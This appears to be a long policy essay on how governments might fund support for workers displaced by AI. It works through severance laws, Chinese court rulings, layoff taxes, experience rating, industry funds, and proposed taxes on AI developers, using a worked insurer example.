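The employer's incentive reverses if someone else pays. Suppose a tax on developers funds extra benefits for workers displaced by AI. The insurer would lose nothing by ticking the box, and its agents would leave with more money, which might reduce the pressure on it to offer severance. The agents and their union would also want the box ticked. The developers paying the tax would have a reason to object, but they would have no say unless the law let them contest the decision, and that right would make each case slower and more expensive.

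General taxation creates the same incentive, since taxpayers also have no part in filling in the employer's form. Employers attribute about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI, while Americans lose about 1.7 million jobs a month to layoffs and discharges. If employers relabelled 5% of those layoffs and discharges as AI losses, the fund would receive about 85,000 claims a month. Officials would then have to refuse many claims or ask for more money, as they did with TAA in the early 1980s.

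### Helping displaced workers regardless of cause

A government can avoid these incentives by helping every displaced worker on the same terms. No one would gain from giving a false reason for a job loss, and help could start as soon as a worker filed for UI. In 1973, President Nixon similarly proposed phasing out TAA and giving all unemployed workers more generous benefits.

Leibenluft thinks most help for workers displaced by AI should be universal in practice, because AI is likely to affect many industries. He also objects to giving much more help to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. He would add targeted support for people who face particular harm, but only on top of a universal programme.

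The main objection to a universal scheme is its cost, because on the figures above it could cover more than 100 people for every one whose employer attributes the job loss to AI. Many of them would need little help, because they find work quickly or had only just started the job. A scheme could limit long-term support to people with several years' service or long unemployment. States already collect wage and benefit records that would help them check both, but no state has a reliable record of which layoffs AI caused.

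A universal scheme may still give too little to people whose whole occupation is shrinking. Layoffs caused by trade appear to have done more damage than other layoffs because they were concentrated, and support agents could face a similar problem if call centres everywhere bought the same software. One compromise is to presume the cause of a job loss instead of requiring proof. The federal black lung programme presumes that mining caused a miner's black lung if the miner worked in coal mines for at least ten years, unless evidence shows otherwise. A law could likewise presume that AI displaced any experienced worker who loses a job in an occupation on an official list.

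Officials could draw up such a list from data on employment and AI use without asking employers why they dismissed anyone. California has begun collecting some of this data. In May 2026, Newsom ordered the state's employment department to build a dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, using UI data. A list would misclassify some people. Support agents whom a shrinking insurer dismissed for reasons unrelated to AI would qualify, while the 12 Montefiore nurses probably would not, because hospitals elsewhere are still hiring nurses.

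## Charging the firms that deploy AI

The deploying firm decides on the layoffs and knows whom it dismissed, so it is the easiest payer to identify. Laws and union contracts have required employers to pay for job losses through severance, layoff taxes and contributions to shared funds. Most of these charges apply without proof that AI caused the layoff.

### Severance pay in New Jersey

More than 2,000 people in New Jersey lost their jobs when Toys R Us went bankrupt and closed its American shops in 2018. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the state responded by making severance pay compulsory in mass layoffs. The rule took effect on 10 April 2023 and applies to employers with at least 100 employees nationwide, including part-time staff, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These employers must pay severance if they dismiss at least 50 people in the state within 30 days.

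Each worker receives a week's pay for every full year of service, with no upper limit, even if the employer gave the required 90 days' notice. An employer that gives less notice owes each worker another four weeks' pay. Workers cannot sign away the money unless the state labour commissioner or a court approves, according to National Law Review.

The law would cover the insurer's 100 agents if they worked in New Jersey, but the federal notice law would not cover them. An agent earning $45,000 would get about $1,700 after two years' service and $17,300 after 20. If the agents averaged two years' service, the insurer would pay about $173,000. It saves about $3.15 million a year on those jobs after paying for the AI service, so it would recover the severance in under three weeks.

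The penalty for skipping notice is also weak. An agent's wages over the 90-day notice period come to about $11,100, while the extra severance owed for skipping notice is about $3,500. An insurer whose AI service was already running would save money by dismissing the agents immediately and paying the penalty.

No agency makes employers pay, so workers have to sue. According to the New Jersey Department of Labor's *File a WARN Notice*, the department can neither enforce the state's WARN law nor write rules under it. Raisner Roupinian (2021), a law firm that represents workers, notes that they can sometimes sue a parent company, or even individual owners and managers, which matters when the employer has no money. A trade association of large employers asked a federal court to strike the law down, arguing that federal rules on employee benefits override it. In April 2023 the court found that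 the association had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether they do (Jones Day, 2023).

Severance replaces some lost income, but the Swedish study of notice periods gave no sign that it gets people into new jobs sooner.

### Dismissals for AI in Chinese courts

Chinese law requires severance for most dismissals that are not the worker's fault, at a month's pay for each year of service. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. Employers may end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several courts have decided that replacing a worker with AI does not meet this condition.

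Beijing's labour bureau published one such case in December 2025. A man hired in 2009 to collect map data by hand lost his job in late 2024, after his employer switched to automated collection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the arbitrators and two courts regarded the switch as a business decision whose risks the employer should have foreseen, and had passed on to the man by dismissing him. Doubling the standard compensation for his 15 years' service would give him about two and a half years' pay.

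A Hangzhou worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the answers of AI models for a financial technology company. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed him when he refused it. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that he won more than 260,000 yuan, or about ten months' pay. The company lost in arbitration, in the district court and on appeal, according to KPBS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) reports that the appeal court noted the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty. The court also found the pay cut unreasonable.

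In a Guangzhou case reported in July 2026, a technology company dismissed a graphic designer after three years and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Arbitrators accepted the company's reasons, but a district court ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the appeal court agreed. The company still employed designers on larger projects and had never discussed moving him to that work. *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026) quotes an appeal judge as saying that a company that cuts its costs with AI should take responsibility for resettling its staff.

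The rulings reported in Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) are narrower than the headline suggests. The courts rejected one legal ground for dismissal. Employers can still negotiate a departure or carry out an "economic layoff" of at least 20 people or 10% of their staff. *Employment 2025* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists introducing a major technological innovation among the permitted reasons for such layoffs, provided the employer still needs fewer people after changing employment contracts.

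A Chinese insurer could therefore probably dismiss 100 agents lawfully if it followed the procedure. An agent with two years' service and the same $45,000 salary would receive $7,500, more than four times the New Jersey amount. If the insurer used the wrong legal ground, it would owe the agent $15,000. The rulings help most when an employer replaces people one at a time, whereas American notice and severance laws protect only people laid off in large groups.

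### The case for a layoff tax

A Chinese judge has to decide whether an employer had good enough reasons to end a job. In *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection*, Blanchard and Tirole (2006) argue that firms are better placed than judges to decide this, provided they bear the cost. Blanchard and Tirole propose a tax on each layoff, equal in the simplest case to the unemployment benefits the dismissed worker will draw.

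In the basic model, a worker earns a wage w. An unemployed worker has free time and odd jobs worth b to them, plus a state benefit μ. The firm pays a payroll tax τ while it employs the worker and a layoff tax f if it dismisses the worker. It therefore dismisses anyone whose output is worth less than w + τ − f.

The best arrangement meets two conditions. Workers should be equally well off with or without a job, so w = b + μ. Firms should dismiss only workers whose output is worth less than b, so w + τ − f = b. Together these give f − τ = μ. If the taxes raise exactly enough to pay the benefits, the payroll tax is zero and

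f = μ.

Suppose an insurer pays an agent $45,000. The agent would receive $20,000 in benefits if laid off and values being out of work at $25,000. If an AI service could do the job for $35,000, the insurer would save $10,000 by replacing the agent, but only because the public would pay the benefits. A $20,000 layoff tax would raise the cost of replacement to $55,000, so the insurer would keep the agent. If the service cost $13,500, replacement would cost $33,500 including the tax, so the insurer would still replace the agent, and its tax would pay for the benefits. The tax therefore prevents only automation that is profitable because the public pays the benefits.

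Severance would work equally well in this simple case, because the firm could pay the $20,000 directly to the agent. Blanchard and Tirole then add complications that change the right size of the tax:

- If losing a job hurts people in ways that money cannot repair, the tax should exceed the benefits, so that firms dismiss fewer people.
- If firms have little cash, the tax should be lower, and lower from the first layoff. A full-rate tax that stopped when the cash ran out would make every further layoff free.
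- If some firms or workers are more prone to layoffs and officials cannot identify them in advance, a lower tax avoids penalising them too heavily.

They suspect the first complication matters a great deal but say the evidence is too thin to recommend a rate. They also think most layoffs happen at financially healthy firms, so they would rather charge small firms less than reduce the tax for everyone. In the model, which covers a single period, unemployment benefits are fully adequate for the worker. But American benefits replace only a small part of what an agent could lose over a career, so a tax equal to those benefits would leave most of the loss with the worker.

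### Experience rating in practice

American states already have a rough version of the layoff tax. They raise an employer's unemployment insurance tax when its former workers claim benefits, a practice known as experience rating. Wisconsin pioneered it in the 1930s. The system's designer, the economist John Commons, borrowed the idea from insurance against workplace injuries and hoped that employers would lay off fewer people if they paid for unemployment (Darling 2024, *Creating a More Dynamic Unemployment Insurance System*).

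*Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer* (Duggan, Johnston and Guo, 2022) describes the two main ways states calculate the unemployment insurance tax. Some divide the benefits that a firm's former workers claimed over the past three to five years by the firm's taxable payroll, and set a higher rate when the ratio is higher. Others keep a running account for each employer, adding the taxes it pays and subtracting the benefits its former workers draw, and raise the rate as the balance falls. Both methods cap the rate and tax only part of each worker's pay.

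These limits can keep an employer's tax bill well below the cost of its layoffs. Suppose the insurer employs only its 400 agents and dismisses 100, who each receive half pay for 16 weeks, at a total cost of about $692,000. The table shows the most tax that each of four states could collect from the insurer in a year on the wages of the 300 remaining agents. The figures for California and Oregon come from Duggan and colleagues, those for New York from Bloomberg Tax's *New York Releases 2025 Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates* (2025), and those for Oklahoma from the State of Oklahoma's *Important Numbers for 2025*.

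| State | Taxable part of a $45,000 salary | Top rate | Most tax per agent | If 300 agents remain | If 100 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $7,000 | 6.2% | $434 | $130,000 | $43,000 |
| New York | $12,800 | 9.9% | $1,267 | $380,000 | $127,000 |
| Oregon | $45,000 | 5.4% | $2,430 | $729,000 | $243,000 |
| Oklahoma | $28,200 | 9.2% | $2,594 | $778,000 | $259,000 |

In California, the insurer would have to pay the top rate for more than five years to cover the benefits. In Oregon or Oklahoma, it could cover them within a year. The true penalties are smaller than these figures, because the insurer would have paid some tax even without layoffs. An employer already at the top rate may pay nothing more for another layoff. The separate federal tax, usually at most $42 a year per worker (Department of Labor, 2023), does not rise with layoffs.

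States collect the charge as a percentage of the remaining payroll, so an employer that automates more has less payroll to tax. The last column shows this problem, which matters more for AI than for ordinary layoffs. If the insurer dismissed 300 agents and kept 100, the benefits would triple to about $2.1 million, the maximum tax would fall by two-thirds, and California would need almost 50 years to recover the money.

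Darling cites a Labor Department estimate that the average firm repays about 29% of the benefits from an additional layoff. At that rate the insurer would pay about $200,000, or $2,000 for each of the 100 agents. Its savings from the automation would cover that in a little over three weeks and the full cost of the benefits in about 11. Even a layoff tax that charged the full cost would therefore be unlikely to prevent this automation, but it would move nearly $500,000 of the cost from other employers to the insurer.

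Experience rating also gives employers a reason to keep people from claiming unemployment benefits. Darling reports that many firms contest claims or fail to tell departing workers about the benefits, and that some make working conditions worse so that people quit. A bigger layoff tax would strengthen this incentive.

### Funds on the docks and railways

Employers can also pay into a shared fund before anyone loses a job. The best-known American example is the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which the Pacific coast longshoremen's union signed with the employers' association in 1960, as machinery and containers arrived on the docks. The union gave up work rules that kept gangs large, and the employers promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. The employers also paid about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with an earlier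 contribution.

The fund guaranteed weekly earnings if machinery reduced the available work, and it gave men with 25 years' service $7,920 when they retired, in addition to their pensions. Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the fund hardly needed to pay the wage guarantee, and employers saved far more from faster cargo handling than they contributed. But the agreement did not protect casual workers or partially registered men. The favorable conditions also did not last, and in 1971 the union struck for more than four months, partly to win a stronger pay guarantee.

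The Pacific employers raised the money by charging for each ton of cargo. They measured cars by volume, and Volkswagen complained that the levy added more than 20% to the cost of unloading its cars but only about 2% for most other cargo. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the employers should have submitted the levy to the federal shipping regulator. Any industry-wide fund needs a formula for dividing the cost among firms that use the technology in different ways.

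In 1960 an arbitrator set a royalty of between 35 cents and $1 a ton on cargo shipped in containers on the Atlantic coast. Employers there still pay royalties, and dockers receive most of the money as an annual bonus. In 2011 the payments totaled about $232 million, an average of $15,500 for each eligible worker. The bonus rewards people who still have dock jobs for accepting containers, but does nothing for those who left the industry or never got into it.

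Railway workers have more generous protection after a merger. Under conditions that federal regulators adopted in 1979, a worker who loses a job because of an approved merger receives full former pay, less unemployment benefits and earnings from other work, for as long as the worker had been with the railway, up to six years. The worker must identify the merger and explain how it affected the job, and the railway must then prove that something else was responsible. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the records, which would also make sense in a dispute over AI.

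If the same rule covered the insurer, an agent with two years' service could receive up to $90,000, more than the estimated loss of $63,000. The deduction for other earnings gives workers little reason to take a new job while the payments last. The rule applies only to mergers and similar transactions, so a railway that replaces staff with machines owes nothing under it.

Congress made an even more generous promise when it reorganised the bankrupt railways of the north-east in the 1970s. It offered many of their workers protection until age 65 and, because the railways could not have paid, set aside $250 million of public money. The money ran out, and in 1981 Congress replaced the promise with a much smaller package.

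### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish employers and unions run funds, called councils, that focus on finding people new jobs. The council for white-collar workers in private firms dates from 1974, and a similar one for blue-collar workers from 2004. Employers paid each council about 0.3% of payroll for most of its history. Advisers can help workers with job applications, training or plans to start a business, starting during their notice period. The white-collar council also tops up the income of some older workers with long service.

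At 0.3%, the insurer would pay $54,000 a year for its 400 agents, or $135 each. It would owe the same amount whether or not it dismissed anyone. Its workers would still receive help if it went bankrupt, because the other firms would keep paying into the fund.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced workers in Sweden found another job within a year, one of the highest rates it had found. The councils probably contributed, but the figure does not show how many people would have found work without them, and Swedish workers also benefit from long notice and strong demand for skilled staff. The councils' own success rates have the same weakness.

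Sweden's job security councils cover workers through union agreements, which apply to about nine in ten Swedish employees but few private-sector employees in the United States. In 2022 Sweden opened a public version for people without such an agreement and began paying adults up to 80% of their wages while they study, mostly at public expense. American employers would be unlikely to create such councils voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to require them to contribute.

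Flat contributions do not deter layoffs. Blanchard and Tirole criticise European unemployment insurance for this, and add that a payroll tax makes keeping workers more expensive. The insurer's contribution would also fall from $54,000 to $40,500 after it dismissed 100 agents. A charge on tonnage does not fall when a port cuts dockers, because the port handles just as much cargo.

### Dismissal costs and hiring

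Employers that must pay to dismiss workers may dismiss fewer, but they may also hire fewer. Duggan and colleagues studied experience rating, under which an employer's unemployment insurance taxes can rise after it lays people off. They compared how the same industries responded to national booms and slumps in 46 states with different taxes from 2001 to 2019. The average state charged an employer $89 per worker in the first year for laying off 10% of its staff. This small penalty reduced job cuts in a slump by about a tenth, so employment that would have fallen by 9% fell by about 8%. They estimate that experience rating prevented 852,000 layoffs in 2008, and they found no matching reduction in hiring during booms.

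That result may not carry over to AI. In a recession, an employer that expects customers to return has reason to keep trained staff for a few months, and a small penalty can be enough to persuade it to do so. But an insurer that has installed an AI service saves $31,500 a year on each post and does not expect to need the agents again.

Other research has found effects on hiring. Duggan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by one of them, Andrew Johnston, which used Florida tax records and found that higher unemployment insurance taxes led firms to hire less but did not change wages or make firms more likely to close. Darling cites Federal Reserve research in which a 5% increase in experience rating reduced job creation by 1.5%. In Italy, a 1990 law made dismissals more expensive for firms with fewer than 15 employees. The economists Adriana Kugler and Giovanni Pica compared these firms with larger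 ones and found that both hiring and departures fell in the smaller firms.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The Florida study measured what firms did after their tax rose, when they had less money for new staff. Duggan and colleagues measured how the prospect of a penalty affected job cuts. A charge due well after a layoff could therefore protect some existing jobs but later reduce hiring at the firms that paid it.

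The effect on hiring also depends on the size of the charge. Suppose the insurer thinks there is an even chance that AI will take over a new agent's job after two years. New Jersey's severance would add about $870 to the expected cost of hiring the agent, and a layoff tax equal to 16 weeks of benefits would add about $3,500, or 8% of a year's salary. The railway rule could add up to $45,000, and few insurers would hire an agent on those terms.

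Darling argues that experience rating particularly discourages firms from hiring young people, whom they regard as riskier. He wants to abolish it, though his evidence is stronger on hiring in general than on hiring young people. The concern is still serious for AI, because its effects have been easiest to see in entry-level hiring. A heavy charge on dismissals could protect the insurer's current agents while making it harder for new ones to be hired.

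### Employers that owe little or nothing

The insurer can avoid a charge on dismissals by leaving posts empty when people quit, as it did with 50 of its 150 posts. This is the gentlest way to shrink a workforce, and the Pacific dock employers also used it. If severance or a layoff tax encouraged more employers to wait for people to leave, current workers would benefit, but people looking for their first job would find fewer openings.

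Employers can also use contractors instead of employees. If the agents had been independent contractors, the insurer could have ended their contracts without severance or a rise in its unemployment insurance tax. Darling notes that companies in the "gig" economy pay no unemployment insurance taxes for their contractors. An early version of California's SB 951 would have counted contractors with at least six months' work as workers, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A charge on deploying firms would need a similar rule to avoid rewarding the firms that offer the least secure work.

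A charge due only at layoff is least reliable when workers need it most, because a failing company may have no money left. Blanchard and Tirole warn that owners may arrange their finances so that there is nothing to collect, and suggest having firms deposit money when they create a job. That would protect workers but tie up cash that a small company might need to grow. New Jersey exempts companies with fewer than 100 employees from its severance requirement, which leaves their workers without guaranteed severance. A shared fund covers those workers at a lower cost to each employer.

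A new company that never employed the displaced workers is harder to charge. Suppose a rival insurer opens in New York with 20 employees and an AI service that answers every call. It has nobody to dismiss, so it owes no severance. As a new employer it pays the state's standard unemployment insurance rate of 4.1%, about $10,500 a year in total, while the older insurer with its 300 remaining agents could pay up to $380,000. The older insurer has higher costs because it once employed people, and if it loses customers to the rival it will have to dismiss more agents. A fee on every insurance policy, like the dockers' charge on every ton, would reach both companies, but it would also charge an insurer that had kept all its agents.

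## Charging the firms that develop AI

A developer levy would tax the AI sales of companies that train models and sell access to them. Unlike severance, it would reach the new insurer with 20 employees, because that insurer's AI supplier would owe the tax just as the older insurer's supplier would. A handful of companies sell most of the AI that American businesses use, so the government would collect from a few large payers instead of millions of employers. It would not need to find out why any particular agent lost a job, and it could raise money before the layoffs happen.

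Faivre and Cen add that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to audit them. Congress can also pass a tax bill with a simple majority in the Senate through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority.

### What a levy can measure

Developers already count tokens to bill their larger customers, as Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). Under a token tax, each developer would total the tokens it processed, calculate the tax and file a return, which auditors could check against its bills to customers. The tax could be a fixed sum per million tokens or a percentage of their price. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge at the point of sale, backed by staged audits, in *Token Taxes*.

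A revenue tax works much the same way, except that the developer reports its revenue from AI. Deciding which revenue counts is difficult. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its office programs may charge one price for the whole package. A company that uses its own model internally has no sale to report, and one that sells to its own subsidiary can set an artificially low price.

A government can also tax the computing power behind AI, usually through data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen note that separating the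 power used for AI from the power used for other computing is much harder.

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centre operators on their gross receipts, or total sales before expenses. The committee's Democratic staff suggest a "low single-digit rate" in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Some operators run their own AI in their own buildings and so have no sales to tax. For the largest, the staff would set a minimum taxable amount equal to the cost of running the data centre plus a profit margin, and tax that amount or actual sales, whichever was higher. If a data centre cost $800 million a year to run and the margin were 15%, the operator would be taxed on at least $920 million and, at an assumed rate of 3%, would pay at least $27.6 million.

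Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company with 100 shares to issue another 100 to the Treasury, giving the public half of the company. The Treasury could collect the tax without knowing what the company was worth. The bill applies to businesses that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the computing equipment they use, or advanced robotics, so it would reach chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers.

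Sanders's tax would require the company to match every later issue of shares, though it is often described as a one-time levy. If the company sold 20 new shares to investors or gave them to staff, it would owe the Treasury another 20. The existing owners would give up nearly twice as much of the company as without the matching rule, which makes the levy partly a continuing tax on raising money.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

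Casar introduced the most detailed of the developer levies, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, in August 2026 with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, it would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models. Each would pay the larger of two amounts every year:

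- 2% of V, the market value of the tokens it processed
- 3% of R, its revenue from AI services, including sales to related companies

Suppose that half of the $2 million a year the insurer pays for its AI service goes to the developer. If the developer charges the market price, V and R are both $1 million, and it would owe the larger of $20,000 on the tokens and $30,000 on the revenue. The token amount is larger only when V is more than one and a half times R, which could happen if a developer offers a free chatbot or deep discounts. A developer that processed $10 million worth of tokens but earned only $2 million would owe $200,000 on its tokens instead of $60,000 on its revenue.

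The vendor might owe the tax as well, because it sells access to the developer's model inside its own product. In that case the government would tax the same tokens twice, once in the developer's revenue and again in the vendor's. A vendor that trained its own model would avoid the double tax, which would favour large companies that build both the model and the product.

The rates depend on U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5% or less, and both rise as U-4 climbs above that. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above the ordinary unemployment rate, which was 4.1% in October 2026, so the starting rates would apply today. Casar compares this design to the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone companies a fee that officials adjust every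 quarter to cover the cost of subsidised phone service.

This trigger spares officials from deciding whether AI caused the unemployment, but it means that a recession caused by a banking crisis would raise the tax on developers just as their customers were cutting back. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. AI could also do considerable harm without raising the tax, for example if displaced agents quickly found worse-paid jobs. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year for five years to study such effects, including lower pay and shorter hours.

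The tax would pay for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The administration would award competitive grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, housing construction and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, at 30 hours a week or more, with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the money could go to existing federal training programmes.

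In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that Americans want to work, and called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic". But the starting rates would pay for few jobs. The insurer has eliminated 150 jobs, and the $30,000 a year from its AI would not cover the wages of even one $45,000 job.

### Models that nobody sells

Developers may earn nothing from open-weight models, so the Act would charge the companies that deploy them, but only those that use them to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

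With this rule, the sponsors accept that a levy on developers can reach only AI that somebody sells. They also give up the levy's main administrative advantages wherever the rule applies. The Treasury would have to find what could be thousands of firms running open-weight models and estimate what their tokens would have cost on the market. It would then have to apply a cause test to decide whether each firm had used the model to save on staff.

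That decision could be hard in the insurer's case. If its vendor switched to an open-weight model, the vendor would run the model and the insurer would cut the staff. The vendor could say that it had not reduced its own workforce, and the insurer could say that it had not deployed a model. The new insurer with 20 employees could argue that it had no workforce to reduce.

If the Treasury charged the insurer anyway and valued the tokens at $500,000, the 2% tax would be $10,000 a year, or $100 for each dismissed agent. If officials detected one false denial in ten, a fine of just over $900 per agent would make honesty cheaper than lying. Under the New York bill, which would require 90 days' pay, the fine would have to be about $100,000 per agent. The small charge gives firms little reason to lie, but it also gives officials little reason to investigate, since proving that AI had cut the insurer's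 staff costs could easily cost more than $10,000.

The rule would also tax the same use differently depending on the model. If a hospital bought a commercial model to help nurses write up their notes, the developer would owe the tax, but if it used an open-weight model, nobody would. A gap of 2% or 3% is unlikely to change many buyers' choices, but it would widen as unemployment rose.

Wyden's tax deals with open-weight models more simply. The operator of an American data centre would owe it whichever model its customers ran, so a vendor that rented servers there could not avoid the tax by switching models. But the staff would exempt small facilities that a company owns to serve its own workforce, so some firms that ran their own models would pay nothing. The tax would also apply to much computing that has little to do with AI, such as streaming films.

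### How the proposals compare

In a 2025 interview with the news site Axios, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a levy of 3% of revenue from model use, according to The AI Daily Brief. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a 10% surcharge on token charges. He argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that Congress should begin collecting at once and decide later how to pay the money out, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs or when.

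The table applies each proposal to the insurer's AI service, on the assumption that the developer spends $500,000 of its $1 million on data centre capacity and that Wyden's rate is 3%.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Yearly tax on the insurer's AI | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Token value or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | $30,000 | Public jobs and some training |
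| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3% | $30,000 | Redistribution, with no details |
| Weinberg | Token charges | 10% | $100,000 | Displaced workers, in a form to be decided |
| Wyden | Data centre receipts | Low single digits | $15,000 | Undecided |
| Sanders | Shares in AI companies | 50% | None directly | Payments to everyone and public services |

None of these taxes would change the insurer's decision, even if the developer passed on the whole amount. The AI service saves about $4.7 million a year, 47 times the largest tax in the table. Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, but a 10% tax on the wages of the 150 agents would have been $675,000 a year, compared with $100,000 on the tokens that replaced them. Casar also wants to offset the payroll taxes that employers save by automating, but the tax in his bill would recover only $30,000.

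Weinberg's surcharge would equal about 5% of the full price of the AI service. That is close to the temporary rates recommended by Beraja and Zorzi and by Rebelo and colleagues for slowing automation. The 3% taxes would add about 1.5%.

The levy would also raise little compared with what the workers lose. The developer earns about $10,000 a year for each dismissed agent. Over ten years, a 3% levy on that revenue would raise $3,000 per agent and a 10% levy $10,000, while each agent loses an estimated $63,000. The fund could pay agents more only by using levies on AI sales that displaced nobody.

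The same limit applies nationally. Helping 1 million displaced workers would cost about $21 billion if spending per person matched that of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Raising that much would require $700 billion of taxable AI sales a year with a 3% levy, or $210 billion with a 10% levy.

Sanders's levy is far larger. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz put the value of the public's shares at $7 trillion. They developed the idea of taxing AI companies in shares, and they argue that the cost would fall mainly on shareholders. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American.

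The fund may not have that much cash. The bill bars spending that would require the fund to sell its shares, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell some shares regularly or to borrow against them. The estimate also depends on share prices, which could fall once investors knew that the company had to match every new share with one for the government.

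There is also little legal precedent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but half of a company is a much larger demand, and its owners would probably argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

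### Can developers avoid the tax?

Developers write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could owe less under a fixed tax per token by making each token longer. The commentator Dave Friedman raised this objection to a per-token charge proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, according to Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). Casar says he chose to tax the higher of two amounts to prevent developers from doing this.

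The bill also has a simpler defence, since it taxes the value of tokens rather than their number. If a developer doubled both the length and the price of its tokens, V would stay the same. Officials would still have trouble valuing tokens that nobody buys, such as those a developer's own staff use. They could start from the developer's list prices, but large customers often pay less, and a model the developer keeps for itself has no list price.

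Friedman also argues that falling prices would make a fixed charge unworkable, because the price of a token has dropped about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge that began at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. The 200-fold figure probably describes the cost of the same quality of answer, and many customers use the savings to buy better models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. A fixed charge would still need constant revision.

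A percentage tax avoids that problem, but it could raise less money even as AI use grows. Casar argues that revenue from an AI tax would grow along with AI use and the layoffs it causes. But if prices fell by 90% while use grew fivefold, the developer's revenue would halve, and so would the tax. The higher rates that come with rising unemployment might make up the difference, but only after people had lost their jobs. So far, demand has grown quickly enough to increase developers' revenue despite lower prices.

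### Use that moves abroad

If Congress taxed only American developers, the insurer's vendor could buy from a foreign developer instead. Friedman calls such a tax a subsidy for foreign AI. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favours lower taxes, similarly says Wyden's plan could push data centre investment overseas. Casar replies that he does not want a race to the bottom with China in which workers in both countries lose.

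A better reply is to tax the sale where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues recommend this because it captures the value of AI where people use it, even if the computers are abroad. A foreign developer that sold to the insurer's vendor would owe the same tax as an American one. If the foreign developer refused to file a return, the vendor could withhold the tax from its payment to the developer and send it to the government. Wyden's staff propose such a withholding tax for data centres in space, though they have not decided how to treat foreign data centres on the ground.

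Countries without large AI developers would depend on such rules. Wossnig simulates an economy, modelled on Britain, that pays foreign companies for AI. Taxes on company profits, robots, computing power and tokens largely miss this income because it leaves the country as licence fees. A tax on local sales or on the outgoing payments reaches it. Wossnig disagrees less with Irwin and colleagues about token taxes than it seems, because a surcharge on local customers' tokens is a tax on local sales. The simulation shows which taxes could work under its assumptions but does not predict how much they would raise.

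A tax on local sales would still miss an open-weight model that an insurer downloads and runs on its own servers. A tax on chips or electricity would cover that use, but it would also cover every other use of the same equipment.

### Taxing AI that helps workers

If the insurer had kept all its agents and used AI to draft their replies, the developer might have sold just as many tokens and owed just as much tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that a token tax applies to productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its costs could spread through the economy because businesses use AI to make other things.

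Wossnig notes that Brookings researchers lean towards taxing AI when consumers buy it and exempting sales between businesses. This would avoid taxing the same product at several stages, but it would exempt the insurer, whose use of AI displaced the agents. Before introducing the bill, Casar suggested instead taxing large corporations at a higher rate than individuals. Neither approach separates AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. To do that, a government would have to examine how each firm used AI, which would bring back the work of tracing job losses.

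The tax on helpful uses is easier to defend if lawmakers think of the levy as insurance, with every user of AI paying a small premium towards the losses of a few. The fund needs money from AI sales that displace nobody, because the sales that do displace people raise too little to compensate them. The argument works at 3%, a rate too low to discourage much use. It is weaker at rates high enough to save jobs, because those rates would also discourage the uses that help people keep their jobs.

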